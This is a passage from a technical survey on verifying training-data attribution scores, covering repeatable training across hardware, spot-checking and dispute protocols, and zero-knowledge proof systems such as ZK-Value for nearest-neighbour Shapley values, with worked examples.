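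Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU. Repeated runs on one type gave identical models, but runs on different types diverged, even with the same software, seed and settings. They note that such models can be equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions. This is a problem for attribution, which often concerns a single prediction.

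Karchmer and colleagues suggest that the verifier could accept models that nearly match, such as those with similar final losses or similar outputs on held-out examples. But the proof allows for only a few false models, and accepting approximate matches could let the prover alter every model slightly. At a tolerance of 0.1, shifting every outcome by 0.001 in the most damaging direction could move the estimated residual by 0.025. Comparing losses is an even weaker check, because two models with the same average loss can disagree about the diagnosis that matters.

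The simplest remedy is to agree on the type of chip in advance. This may be enough for models that fit on one GPU. Larger models need many GPUs, and how the work is divided among them also affects the result. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two GPUs and again on four, with everything else the same. The predictions and the training loss changed, although repeating the two-GPU run gave identical results.

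Several groups have made training repeatable across different hardware:

- Srivastava and colleagues have both parties compute with extra digits and round after each layer, which removes most differences. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one party rounds up and the other down. The prover therefore records which way it rounded, and the verifier copies it.
- Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built a software library called RepOps that performs additions in the same order on every chip.
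- Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used RepOps to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any single training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result.
- Rhyner and colleagues work with 4-bit numbers. These have so few digits that the chip can usually add up their products without any rounding, and then the order makes no difference. Their software detects when this is the case and recomputes the remaining sums exactly.

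| Work | Where training repeats exactly | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 1.2–1.4 times for the prover, 1.3–1.7 for the verifier |
| Arun and colleagues | Different Nvidia GPUs | About 1.6 times for a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times |
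| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia GPUs, different divisions of the work | 1.1–1.8 times, compared with ordinary 4-bit training |

The two RepOps figures differ widely, probably because the later one was measured against a much faster version of ordinary training. Rhyner and colleagues tested exact agreement between AMD and Nvidia chips for only 200 training steps. Even so, their result suggests that training can be made repeatable without taking several times as long.

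Developers also want repeatable training for their own reasons, such as finding bugs. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end. That kind of determinism is enough for the spot checks if the prover and verifier use the same hardware and divide the work the same way.

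The rounding records of Srivastava and colleagues need a lot of storage. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, they take up about 91 megabytes per training step after compression. A full run of 100 passes through CIFAR-10 has some 78,000 steps, so its records would fill about 7 terabytes. In the attribution protocol, the prover does not know which models the verifier will retrain, so it would have to keep records for every model or repeat some runs later.

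Exact matching also makes the protocol fragile. If one honest run in 1,000 fails to repeat because of a hardware fault, a verifier who makes 100 spot checks will reject an honest prover about 10% of the time. With 400 checks, this rises to 33%. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, since the residual estimate can withstand some false models, but would then need more spot checks to catch real cheating.

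### Settling disputes over a mismatch

When a spot check fails, the prover may blame the verifier. The verifier may also be lying, for example if she is a contributor who wants a larger payment. A court or regulator would need a way to tell who is right without retraining the whole model.

Srivastava and colleagues adapt a method that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner devised for blockchains. At regular points in training, each party saves a hash of the model, which is a short digest that changes if any part of the model changes. If the final hashes differ, the parties compare the hashes from halfway through, and keep halving the interval until they find the first point where they disagree. With 1,024 saved points, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then reruns only the short stretch of training before that point to see which party's result is correct.

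In Verde, after finding the disputed training step, the referee also looks for the first operation within it where the two results differ, such as a single matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The parties have to rerun parts of the training to produce more detailed records. Arun and colleagues calculate that this adds less than 6% to the work if each party keeps 20 records at each level of detail.

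Instead of spot-checking the work, a hospital could ask two or more unrelated companies to do all the retraining and act as referee only when their results differ. It would not need to train any models itself. Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one company is honest. But the companies together would do at least twice the work, and if all of them were dishonest, the hospital would accept a false result, so it would want to choose at least one of them itself.

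Donaghy and colleagues share the work another way, by publishing a hash for every training step so that many volunteers can each check a few. In the attribution protocol, a verifier could similarly check single steps from many models instead of retraining a few models in full. Checking one step out of 10,000 takes about a ten-thousandth as much compute as repeating the whole run. But if a prover cheats in only one step, the check is also 10,000 times less likely to find it, so checking single steps saves work only against provers who cheat in many steps.

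### Large models and private data

The protocol limits the number of retrainings, but each one may be very expensive. Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 H100s, or about 34,000 chip-hours. Training on a random half of the data would take about half as long, so 100 retrainings would take around 1.7 million chip-hours. Ordinary training software would reduce this to perhaps 300,000, but Open-1B is far smaller than the leading models. No contributor, doctor or university group could pay for hundreds of retrainings of a frontier model.

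The developer could hardly do the retraining either. Even at a tolerance of 0.1 and with the constants left out, the prover has to train 1,000 extra models. Li and colleagues scored the fine-tuning data of a 70-billion-parameter model in about 400 chip-hours, and checking those scores with this protocol would take many times more compute than producing them did.

The protocol therefore looks most useful for small models and for light fine-tuning, where the developer may already be computing the scores by retraining. One could also apply it to scores from a small stand-in model, if those scores also hold for the large one.

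The verifier needs the training data too, both for the spot checks and for the fresh subsets. This rules out the regulator in the hospital example, but an auditor with permission to see the patient records could act as the verifier.

Sending the models is a smaller problem. A model with 67 million parameters takes up about 270 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 1,000 of them would fit on an ordinary hard drive. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters each would take up 16 terabytes. If training is exactly repeatable, the developer could instead send each model's hash and measured outcome, and the verifier would recompute both for the models it retrains. The verifier would then have to tell the developer which outcomes it wanted.

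### The theory behind the protocol

The idea of hiding questions with known answers among the others comes from Goldwasser and co-workers' original work on PAC verification. One of their protocols uses an algorithm that finds the large terms in a function's Fourier expansion. The algorithm needs the function's values at inputs it chooses, but the verifier has only random examples, so it asks the prover for the values. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the verifier can check some of the answers against examples it already knows. In attribution, the verifier gets its known answers by retraining.

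*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two settings. In one, the prover can ask for the function's value at any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. In the other, both have the same kind of access, but the verifier uses it much less. The attribution protocol belongs to the second setting, because the verifier can train on any subset but has the resources to train on only a few.

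Gur and colleagues also improved the protocol for finding large Fourier terms. In the 2021 version, the verifier needed more examples as the number of inputs, n, grew. In their version, the number of examples depends only on how many terms the verifier wants and how accurately it wants them. For example, the verifier can find roughly the largest term of a yes-or-no function with a fixed number of random examples, whatever the size of n.

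This might suit the doctor better than the contributors. The doctor wants to see the few training cases that mattered most to a diagnosis, and the model's diagnosis is either right or wrong. However, the largest terms might be interactions between several cases instead of the effects of single ones. Contributors need a score for every example, which the largest terms alone do not provide.

PAC verification otherwise deals mostly with simple rules. Gur and colleagues study functions that depend on only a few inputs, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* adds rules that test whether a data point falls inside one of several rectangles. Attribution fits the theory even though it involves neural networks, because the verifier only has to check a weighted sum, however complicated the function it approximates.

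There is also a limit to how much verification can reduce the number of samples needed. In 2023 Saachi Mutreja and Jonathan Shafer proved that when the data come from an unknown source, the number of samples a verifier needs grows at least with the square root of the complexity of the rules being learned. This limit doesn't apply to a verifier of attribution scores, because it decides how to draw the subsets.

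### Certificates that anyone can check

Interactive protocols work less well when many people want to check the same result. If a hundred contributors each send their own list of 1,000 subsets, the developer has to train 100,000 models. Using a single verifier avoids this, but everyone else then has to trust that verifier.

Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, propose a way for users to check a developer's result without contacting the developer. The developer runs a learning algorithm once and publishes the result with a certificate, which any user can check against a modest sample of data from their own setting. If the user's data resemble the developer's, an honest certificate passes with high probability. If a certificate passes, the result is valid for the user's data with high probability, even if the developer cheated or used different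 data.

The certificates cover algorithms that learn through queries, each of which returns an average over the data. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can work this way because each step uses the average gradient. Each query may depend on earlier results, which makes such algorithms prone to overfitting. For k such queries, the learner needs a number of samples that grows roughly with √k. The certificate lists all the results, so the user can work out every query and check all the results in one batch. The number of samples needed then grows only with log k. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14, before factors that depend on the desired accuracy.

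The certificates reduce the data the user needs but not the computation, which is the main thing an outsider lacks when checking attribution scores. Ngo and Kim note that the user has to retrace the steps of the original algorithm, which takes about as long as running it. They also prove that, for a broad class of such protocols, no general method avoids heavy computation.

Ngo and Kim's certificates could cover attribution in principle, but they would not reduce the work of checking it. If the retrained subsets count as the data, each score is the average of f(x)·xᵢ, and no score depends on another. The developer can already compute all the scores in one batch, so the certificate gives the user no advantage. To confirm 50,000 separate scores to a total error of 0.1, the user would need at least 500,000 retrainings, about as many as it takes to compute them. The spot-checking protocol needs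 far fewer because it tests only the total error.

A small change to that protocol would let all contributors use the same round of retraining by the developer. The verifier's only message is a list of random subsets and seeds, which could instead come from a public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw. The developer would train the models once and publish them with the scores. Each contributor could then choose her own secret spot checks and fresh subsets, though she would still need the training data and have to retrain about 1/ε² models herself.

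## Proving the calculation with cryptography

The regulator in the hospital example cannot check scores by retraining, because it is not allowed to see the patient records. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published ZK-Value, a system for checking scores in such cases. The parties first agree on a formula for the scores. The marketplace operator then proves that it correctly applied that formula to the data that the hospitals and the buyer supplied. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without seeing the records.

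### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To commit to its records without revealing them, a hospital hashes them together with a long random number and publishes the digest. Nobody can work out the records from the digest (hiding), and the hospital cannot later produce different records that match it (binding). The random number protects records that are easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash both possible results of a yes-or-no test and see which one matches the digest.

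A Merkle tree extends this to long lists. The owner hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest remains. To reveal one item out of 1,024, the owner shows that item and ten hashes, and anyone can use them to recompute the final digest.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In this case, the statement is that the committed records produce the claimed scores under the agreed formula. Such proofs must be complete and sound, but soundness here means that a prover cannot prove a false statement, not that the scores predict anything well. This guarantee assumes that the prover cannot break the hash function, whereas the spot-checking protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

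To prove a calculation, the prover commits to all the intermediate results and shows that they satisfy a set of equations. If one step multiplies a by b to get c, the equation is ab = c. Additions and multiplications take little computation to prove this way. Comparisons take more. To show that one number is larger than another, the prover usually has to split their difference into binary digits and prove something about each one.

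### Checking a long sum in a few steps

Many of the checks in ZK-Value reduce to confirming the sum of a long hidden list. They use the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and co-workers published in 1992.

Suppose the hidden list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the prover claims that it adds up to 17. Two binary digits, x and y, give the position of each number:

| x | y | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
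| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |

The polynomial g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy takes these four values, and it also has values at points outside the table, such as x = 4 and y = 10. The prover commits to g with a polynomial commitment, which allows it to prove the value of g at any one point later. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 8 + 9 = 17.
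2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. The formula 8 + x gives 12, so the prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 12.
3. The prover sends g(4, y) = 14y − 1. The verifier checks the values at y = 0 and y = 1: −1 + 13 = 12.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 10, for which the formula gives 139. The prover opens its commitment at this one point, and the verifier confirms that g(4, 10) = 139.

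A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 8 + 2x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula is wrong at almost every x the verifier could pick. At x = 4, it gives 16 instead of 12. The prover would then have to support the 16 with another false formula, and opening the commitment at the end would reveal the error. ZK-Value calculates with remainders after division by a prime close to 2⁶⁴, so the verifier picks x at random from about 18 billion billion values and is extremely unlikely to pick one where a false formula gives the right value.

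A list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds. The prover still has to process the whole list, but the verifier checks only 20 short formulas and one opened value.

The prover can also run the exchange alone by replacing each random pick with a hash of all the messages so far. It still cannot know a pick before fixing the message that precedes it. This technique, the Fiat–Shamir transform, turns the exchange into one file that a hundred hospitals, a regulator, or anyone else can check at any time. In the spot-checking protocol, each verifier has to make secret choices and train models.

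### Who does what in ZK-Value

There are four kinds of participant. The hospitals are the data providers. The drug company is the buyer and supplies a validation set that represents its task. The operator computes the scores. The external verifiers, such as regulators, journalists and hospitals that took no part in the sale, have only the published information.

A sale has four phases, the first of which happens only once for the whole marketplace:

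1. **Setup.** The marketplace generates the public parameters for making and checking proofs.
2. **Commit.** Each hospital sends its records to the operator and publishes a commitment to them. The buyer does the same with its validation set.
3. **Valuate.** The operator computes a score for every record and produces one proof that the scores follow from the committed data.
4. **Open.** Each hospital receives the scores of its own records, along with the proof. The other hospitals' scores stay hidden from it.

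If the operator tampers with the scores to move $50,000 away from the small rural hospital, the hospital can detect this with three checks. First, it recomputes the commitment to its own records, which won't match if the operator used different ones. Second, it recomputes the commitment to the scores it received, which won't match if the operator changed them after the calculation. Third, it verifies the proof, which will fail if the operator altered any step between the records and the scores. The proof covers the scores but not the payments, so the hospital also needs the total of all the scores to work out its share of the money.

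The operator sees everyone's records in full, so the hospitals must trust it to keep the data confidential, but they don't have to trust its arithmetic. Wang and colleagues describe the proof as revealing nothing to outsiders beyond the released scores, but they acknowledge in an appendix that the step linking scores to individual providers is "not formally zero-knowledge", because it reveals one random combination of each provider's values. A combination of thousands of values reveals very little, and adding random masks would prevent this leak but require one more commitment.

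The scores themselves can also leak information, because each one depends on everyone else's data, so the privacy-friendly method in *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) adds calibrated noise to them. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the operator would also prove it added the noise honestly.

### Why nearest-neighbour scores are hard to prove

Proving an ordinary Shapley value would mean proving a training run for every group of records. Researchers can prove steps of training, as *VeriDP* does for a privacy-protecting method, but nobody could do this for billions of runs. ZK-Value therefore uses scores that require no training.

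A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training stage. It classifies a new patient by finding the k most similar past patients and taking a vote among their labels. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) shows how to compute the exact Shapley values of all N training points for such a classifier in time proportional to N log N per validation case. Sorting the points by distance takes about as long, and the values depend only on the resulting order. The method, KNN-Shapley, became the usual choice for large datasets.

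Proving this calculation is much harder than doing it. With 9,000 training records, 1,000 validation cases and 30 measurements per record, the operator has to compute 9 million distances, which takes 270 million multiplications, and then rank 9,000 distances for each validation case. Wang and colleagues' server took 25 seconds to do this for a dataset of roughly that size. In a proof, however, the operator has to account for every distance, and ranking consists of comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove.

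### Scoring records by bucket

ZK-Value replaces the k nearest records with the records in the same bucket. Each record is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The operator picks a random plane through the origin and records which side the point is on as one binary digit. Ten planes give ten digits, and records with the same ten digits share one of 1,024 buckets. This is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar items together.

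If the angle between two records is θ degrees, a random plane leaves them on the same side with probability 1 − θ/180. Two records 18 degrees apart therefore agree on each digit 90% of the time and share a bucket 35% of the time, compared with 0.1% for two records at right angles. A single set of planes may split similar records by chance, so the operator repeats the process with 16 independent sets and averages the scores.

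The planes are public, but an operator who could choose them might try thousands of sets and keep the one that favoured its client. A public random draw, held after everyone has committed to their data, would prevent this.

For each validation case, Wang and colleagues define the worth of a group of records as the fraction of its members in the case's bucket that have the right label, meaning the same label as the validation case. A group with no members in the bucket is worth 0. Records in other buckets make no difference, so their score for this case is zero. For a bucket that contains M records, M⁺ of them with the right label, the Shapley values are

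right label: φ = H/M − (M⁺ − 1)(H − 1) / [M(M − 1)]

wrong label: φ = −M⁺(H − 1) / [M(M − 1)]

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. A record alone in its bucket scores 1 if its label is right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a bucket contains three records. A and B have the right label and C has the wrong one, so M = 3, M⁺ = 2 and H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.833. A and B each score 1.833/3 − 0.833/6 ≈ 0.472, and C scores −2 × 0.833/6 ≈ −0.278. We can confirm this by listing every order in which the records could join and how much each changes the fraction of right labels:

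| Order of joining | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/6 | −1/2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1 | −1/2 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.472 | 0.472 | −0.278 |

The three scores add up to 2/3, the fraction of right labels in the whole bucket. In a bucket of 100 records with 60 right labels, each record with a right label scores about 0.027 and each of the others about −0.025. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of these records, but the formula uses only the two counts, 100 and 60.

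ZK-Value makes the proof practical by committing to the number of training records of each class in every bucket. With 16 sets of planes and two classes, this comes to 32,768 counts. It does the same for the validation cases, and for 9,000 training records it adds several lists of 144,000 entries that give each record the counts for its own buckets. With 1,000 validation cases, a direct proof would need 144 million yes-or-no entries to show which records share a bucket with which cases, one for each combination of set, record and case.

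The proof then links these pieces. One part shows that the operator put each record in the right bucket, and sumchecks confirm the counts. Other checks confirm that the scores obey the formula and that each hospital's scores belong to its own records. Since the equations have no division, the operator proves that φ multiplied by M(M − 1) equals the correct number, which for record A is 0.472 × 6 ≈ 2.83. In a test with synthetic data, proving the bucket assignments took about 85% of the proving time, because deciding which side of a plane a record is on requires a comparison, which is slow to prove.

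### How ZK-Value performed

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 12 datasets with one 64-core server. Ten were tables with 5 to 170 columns, and the other two were the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They represented each image by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that an existing neural network had computed from it.

| | Ten tabular datasets | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
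| Records in the dataset | 5,404–10,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Computing the scores | 0.2–0.9 s | 3.3 s | 4.2 s |
| Producing the proof | 6–135 s | 1,445 s | 2,274 s |
| Checking the proof | 0.7–1.4 s | 3.7 s | under 4.6 s |
| Size of the proof | 356–680 MB | 1,164 MB | over 1.2 GB |

They first cut each dataset down to a power of two, so the proofs may cover fewer records than the table lists.

Checking a proof is fast enough for anyone with an ordinary internet connection, but the proof files are large. The smallest dataset contains about 27,000 numbers, which would take up a fifth of a megabyte, while its proof takes up 356 megabytes. Proofs also grow with the number of classes. With 100 classes, a proof for 16,384 synthetic records reached 1.76 gigabytes. The size of the validation set has little effect on the operator's proving time, which changed by less than 7% when the set grew from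 32 to 4,096 cases.

The speed-ups in the paper refer to two different baselines, both of which Wang and colleagues built themselves:

| Baseline | Datasets it could handle | Speed-up in proving time |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley in the same proof system | 7 of 12 | 3.7–20.3 times |
| The bucket method without the counts per bucket | 9 of 12 | 12.6–68.1 times |

The abstract gives only the second range, which measures the benefit of a better encoding of the same scores. The first range compares ZK-Value with the established method. Both baselines ran out of memory on the remaining datasets. Wang and colleagues also tried SP1, a tool that can prove the execution of any program. On the smallest dataset, it used more than 87 gigabytes of memory and had not finished after an hour.

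To test the quality of the scores, Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the training records and checked whether these received low scores. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random corrupted record scores lower than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the corrupted records had wrong labels, ZK-Value's AUROC was within 0.033 of KNN-Shapley's on every dataset. When the measurements had added noise instead, the differences were larger, with ZK-Value ranging from 0.076 worse to 0.156 better, although the paper states that the wrong-label result holds here too.

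AUROC depends only on how the corrupted records rank against the clean ones, so two sets of scores with the same AUROC could divide the $1 million quite differently among hospitals whose records are all clean.

### Proofs by sellers and buyers

ZK-Value relies on one operator that holds everyone's data. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ZK-DaVal, a system without such an operator, in which each seller proves the score of its own data. The scoring method, Gradient Shapley, trains the model on one record at a time, in random order, and credits each record with the change in performance from its training step. ZK-DaVal derives the contributions from the gradients that training already computes, so one proof covers both the training and the scores. It uses the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, which applies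 a sumcheck to each layer of a calculation in turn.

An advantage of this design is that the score depends on the buyer's own neural network. Liu and colleagues tested it with two image classifiers, LeNet-5 and the larger VGG-11, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that checking a proof takes negligible, constant time. But producing a proof is slow. According to Wang and colleagues, the largest LeNet-5 test on MNIST covered 256 images and took about 2,992 seconds per seller. They also object that the buyer has to show its validation data to the sellers, and that every seller has to run its own prover.

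Wang and colleagues compare this with their own proof for MNIST, which took half as long and covered up to 234 times as many images. The comparison favours their system, ZK-Value, because it starts from finished embeddings and mostly involves counting, while ZK-DaVal proves training steps in a neural network. However, Gradient Shapley did poorly in their quality tests, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.81 for wrong labels and about 0.5 for noisy measurements. Basing scores on the buyer's type of model evidently does not guarantee their quality.

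*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier stage of a sale, when a buyer wants to know whether a dataset is worth having and the seller does not want to show it yet. The team presented the protocol at the AsiaCCS security conference in June 2026. It computes a weighted sum of three quantities rather than Shapley values: how badly the buyer's current model does on the data (the loss), how uncertain the model's predictions are, and how varied the data are. In one set of experiments the weights were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The score gives the buyer a rough estimate of how useful one seller's data might be, but it does not divide a payment among several sellers.

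The two sides compute the score together. The seller picks a small set of examples, 50 out of 1,000 in the timing tests, and proves that randomly chosen records each have a similar example in the set. The buyer splits its model into three blocks. Both sides run the first block with secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate on data without revealing it to each other. The seller runs the middle block and the buyer runs the last one, both using zero-knowledge proofs.

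Proving every layer for every example would take too long, so Wong and colleagues use spot checks here too. Each side commits to all the intermediate results and proves only a random sample of them. Suppose a model has 10 layers and a cheater falsifies the results for 10 of 100 examples. Checking 6 layers for each of 25 examples catches the cheater more than 80% of the time and takes 15% of the work of a full proof.

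They also replace the buyer's model with a smaller one that imitates it:

| Dataset | Parameters, original model | Parameters, smaller model | Correlation of their scores | Time with both sides online | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61,706 | 3,968 | 0.87 | 45 s | 13 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 272,474 | 83,126 | 0.85 | 66 s | 13 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,506,276 | 1,727,588 | 0.63 | 15 min | 56 min |

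These times come from running two programs on the same computer. The first block alone required them to exchange about 400 gigabytes for MNIST and 1.36 terabytes for CIFAR-100, mostly during preparation. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost an hour for MNIST and about three hours for CIFAR-100. An earlier system for computing Shapley values with multi-party computation was even slower, taking about 16 hours for 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, according to Wong and colleagues.

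The three systems suit different situations:

| | ZK-Value | ZK-DaVal | PrivaDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the proof | The operator | Each seller | Buyer and seller |
| Score | Shapley value for a vote within buckets | Gradient Shapley | Loss, uncertainty and variety |
| Who sees the sellers' raw data | The operator | Only the seller | Mostly only the seller |
| Does the buyer's model affect the score? | No | Yes | Yes, through a smaller copy |

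### Correct calculations and good scores

Karchmer and colleagues considered this kind of proof and rejected it for two reasons. The first is the extra work for the prover, who may already be using all its available computing power. For ZK-Value, for example, producing a proof took between 23 and 540 times as long as computing the scores. That is practical when the scores take a few seconds, but not when a developer has to train thousands of models to get them.

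Their second reason is that a proof of correct execution does not show that the scores are good. Suppose the parties in the earlier example of three patient records had agreed to use leave-one-out, which gives all the credit to record 3. The scores would be 0, 0 and 10, while the optimal scores are 10 each, so the error gap would be 10² + 10² = 200. The two cheats in that example, halving the scores and favouring record 3, have gaps of only 75 and 25. The honest leave-one-out calculation would pass a cryptographic check even though its scores predict the model's behaviour much worse than either dishonest set.

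The cryptographic check would catch both cheats, however, since neither set of scores follows from the agreed formula. The ZK-Value proof would also fail if even one score were changed. A test of prediction error accepts any scores within the tolerance, so an operator could still move a little money from one hospital to another.

The main reply to Karchmer and colleagues is that the parties can agree on a formula beforehand. Wang and colleagues promise only that the scores follow from the committed data and the agreed valuation function. PrivaDE likewise uses a scoring rule that both sides accept in advance. Data contributors who sign a contract may care most about whether the operator keeps to it. People often divide money by rules that only approximate what each person contributed, such as paying by the hour. A clear rule that everyone can check may cause fewer disputes than a more accurate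 one.

This reply does not help the doctor, because a contract cannot make a formula explain a diagnosis if the formula is unrelated to the model. Contributors have less reason to object if they understand what the formula rewards and have a real say in choosing it. A small hospital that has to accept the operator's standard terms may have no say.

The two checks could also be combined. Before a marketplace adopts a formula, an auditor allowed to see the patient records could test how well its scores predict the results of retraining. The operator's proofs would then show that every sale used the tested formula. The auditor would have to repeat the test periodically, because a formula that works for one kind of data or model may fail for another.

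### What is lost with a formula that is easy to prove

ZK-Value calculates its scores without using the buyer's model. The scores measure how much each record helps a vote among similar records, but the drug company may train a neural network, which learns very differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like KNN-Shapley, assumes the scores also reflect the data's value for other models. Their experiments test how well the scores find corrupted records, but not how well they predict what would happen if the buyer retrained its model without a certain hospital's data.

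Details of the formula also affect who gets paid. The original 2019 version of KNN-Shapley divides the number of correct votes by k even when a group has fewer than k members, so with k = 5, a group of two records that both vote correctly is worth only 0.4. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) proposed dividing by the actual number of votes, which better reflects how such classifiers perform. The new version takes no longer to compute and was better at finding wrong labels on most of the datasets tested. ZK-Value's bucket formula also divides by the actual number. If a marketplace's contracts specified the original version, however, its proofs would still be valid, even though they verified scores from the inferior formula.

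A related problem is that harmful data can earn money. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) reports that some training points with positive scores make the classifier worse. One possible cause is that the bucket formula counts an empty bucket as worth 0. Suppose there are two classes and someone chose every label in a bucket by tossing a coin. On average half the labels are right, so the records share a total score of 1/2, although they are no more useful than guessing. If an empty bucket counted as 1/2, the average total would be zero. In the example with three records, this change would lower A and B from 0.472 to 0.306 each, and C from −0.278 to −0.444.

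A simple formula has little or no sampling error, which gives it a practical advantage over estimates that rely on training many models. Wang and colleagues also tested Data Shapley, which estimates Shapley values by training models on random groups of records. On the tabular datasets, it found wrong labels only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59, while KNN-Shapley scored between 0.59 and 0.97. On the image collections, Data Shapley did not finish within an hour. It might have done better with far more computation, but a marketplace has to choose among scores it has the resources to compute.

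ZK-Value also works only for classification, where each validation case has a label that a record can match. It cannot yet score text used to train a language model, because there is usually no single right answer to match. Wang and colleagues list two open problems, which are supporting generative models and finding formulas that track the buyer's model more closely. Any such formula would have to avoid long searches through the data, since the operator would have to prove every step of the search.

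## Making scores cheap enough for outsiders to compute

If outsiders could compute attribution scores themselves, they would need neither a proof nor the developer's help. A contributor would also get a score for her own data, whereas the retraining tests measure only the total error over all contributors. Computing scores independently has become more plausible since 2022, when scoring one image collection required training more than three million networks.

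The early shortcuts used only the finished model. Researchers adapted influence functions to neural networks in 2017, and in 2023 a method called TRAK made a similar calculation faster by compressing the gradients with random projections. Such scores are poor predictors of how a model changes when it is retrained on different data. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1% portions of an image classifier's training data, and the predictions of the best earlier methods had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the outcomes. Newer methods use information from the whole training run, which makes them more accurate but harder for an outsider to apply.

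### Scores from a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide the credit for each training step among the examples in that step's batch. A step moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the sum of the batch's gradients. Because the move is small, the drop in validation loss is close to a sum of separate contributions:

drop in validation loss due to example i ≈ η · (g_val · gᵢ)

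Here g_val and gᵢ are the gradients of the loss on the validation data and on example i. In a plain sum, an example adds the same amount to any group it joins, so this product is its Shapley value for the step, and there is no need to go through all the possible groups. An example's final score is the sum of its values over all steps, and the scores of all examples add up to roughly the total drop in validation loss during the run.

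Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower, but the formula needs only the dot products between gradients. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each example's gradient has a million entries. Each entry is the product of one number from the layer's input a and one from its output gradient b, both of which ordinary training already computes. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂), which takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

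On GPT-2, the formula's estimates were generally within 10% of the true change in loss at a step. A second-order version, which accounts for curvature and divides credit among similar examples in the same batch, was within 4%. Training the smallest GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, took about four days on one A100. The formula added hardly any time, and the second-order version roughly doubled the training time.

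To test the scores, Wang, Mittal and colleagues removed the texts with negative scores, about 16% of the total, and trained again. The new model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. The scores evidently identify unhelpful data, but the test gives little evidence of how accurately they would divide money among useful contributors.

An example gets credit only for its effect at the moment the model sees it. In the case of the three patient records, suppose the model can learn everything from a record in one step. Whichever of records 1 and 2 comes first then gets all 40 points and the other gets none, whereas the ordinary Shapley value gives each 20. If the scores come from a single run, a developer could favour a client by placing the client's data first.

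The validation data must also be available before training starts, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists among the method's key limitations. That may work for a data marketplace, where the buyer supplies a validation set in advance, but the doctor's question arises only when the model suggests a diagnosis. The developer could save checkpoints and approximate the scores later, but the doctor would then need those checkpoints.

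### Working backwards through training

MAGIC answers questions that arise after training. It gives every example a weight, normally 1, and calculates how the outcome would respond to a slight change in each weight. The calculation runs backwards:

1. Work out how the outcome, such as the loss on one test image, depends on the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters and the batch from the last training step. Calculate how the weight of each example in the batch affects the outcome through that step, and add the result to the example's score.
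3. Work out how the outcome depends on the parameters before that step, and repeat for the previous step until the start of training.

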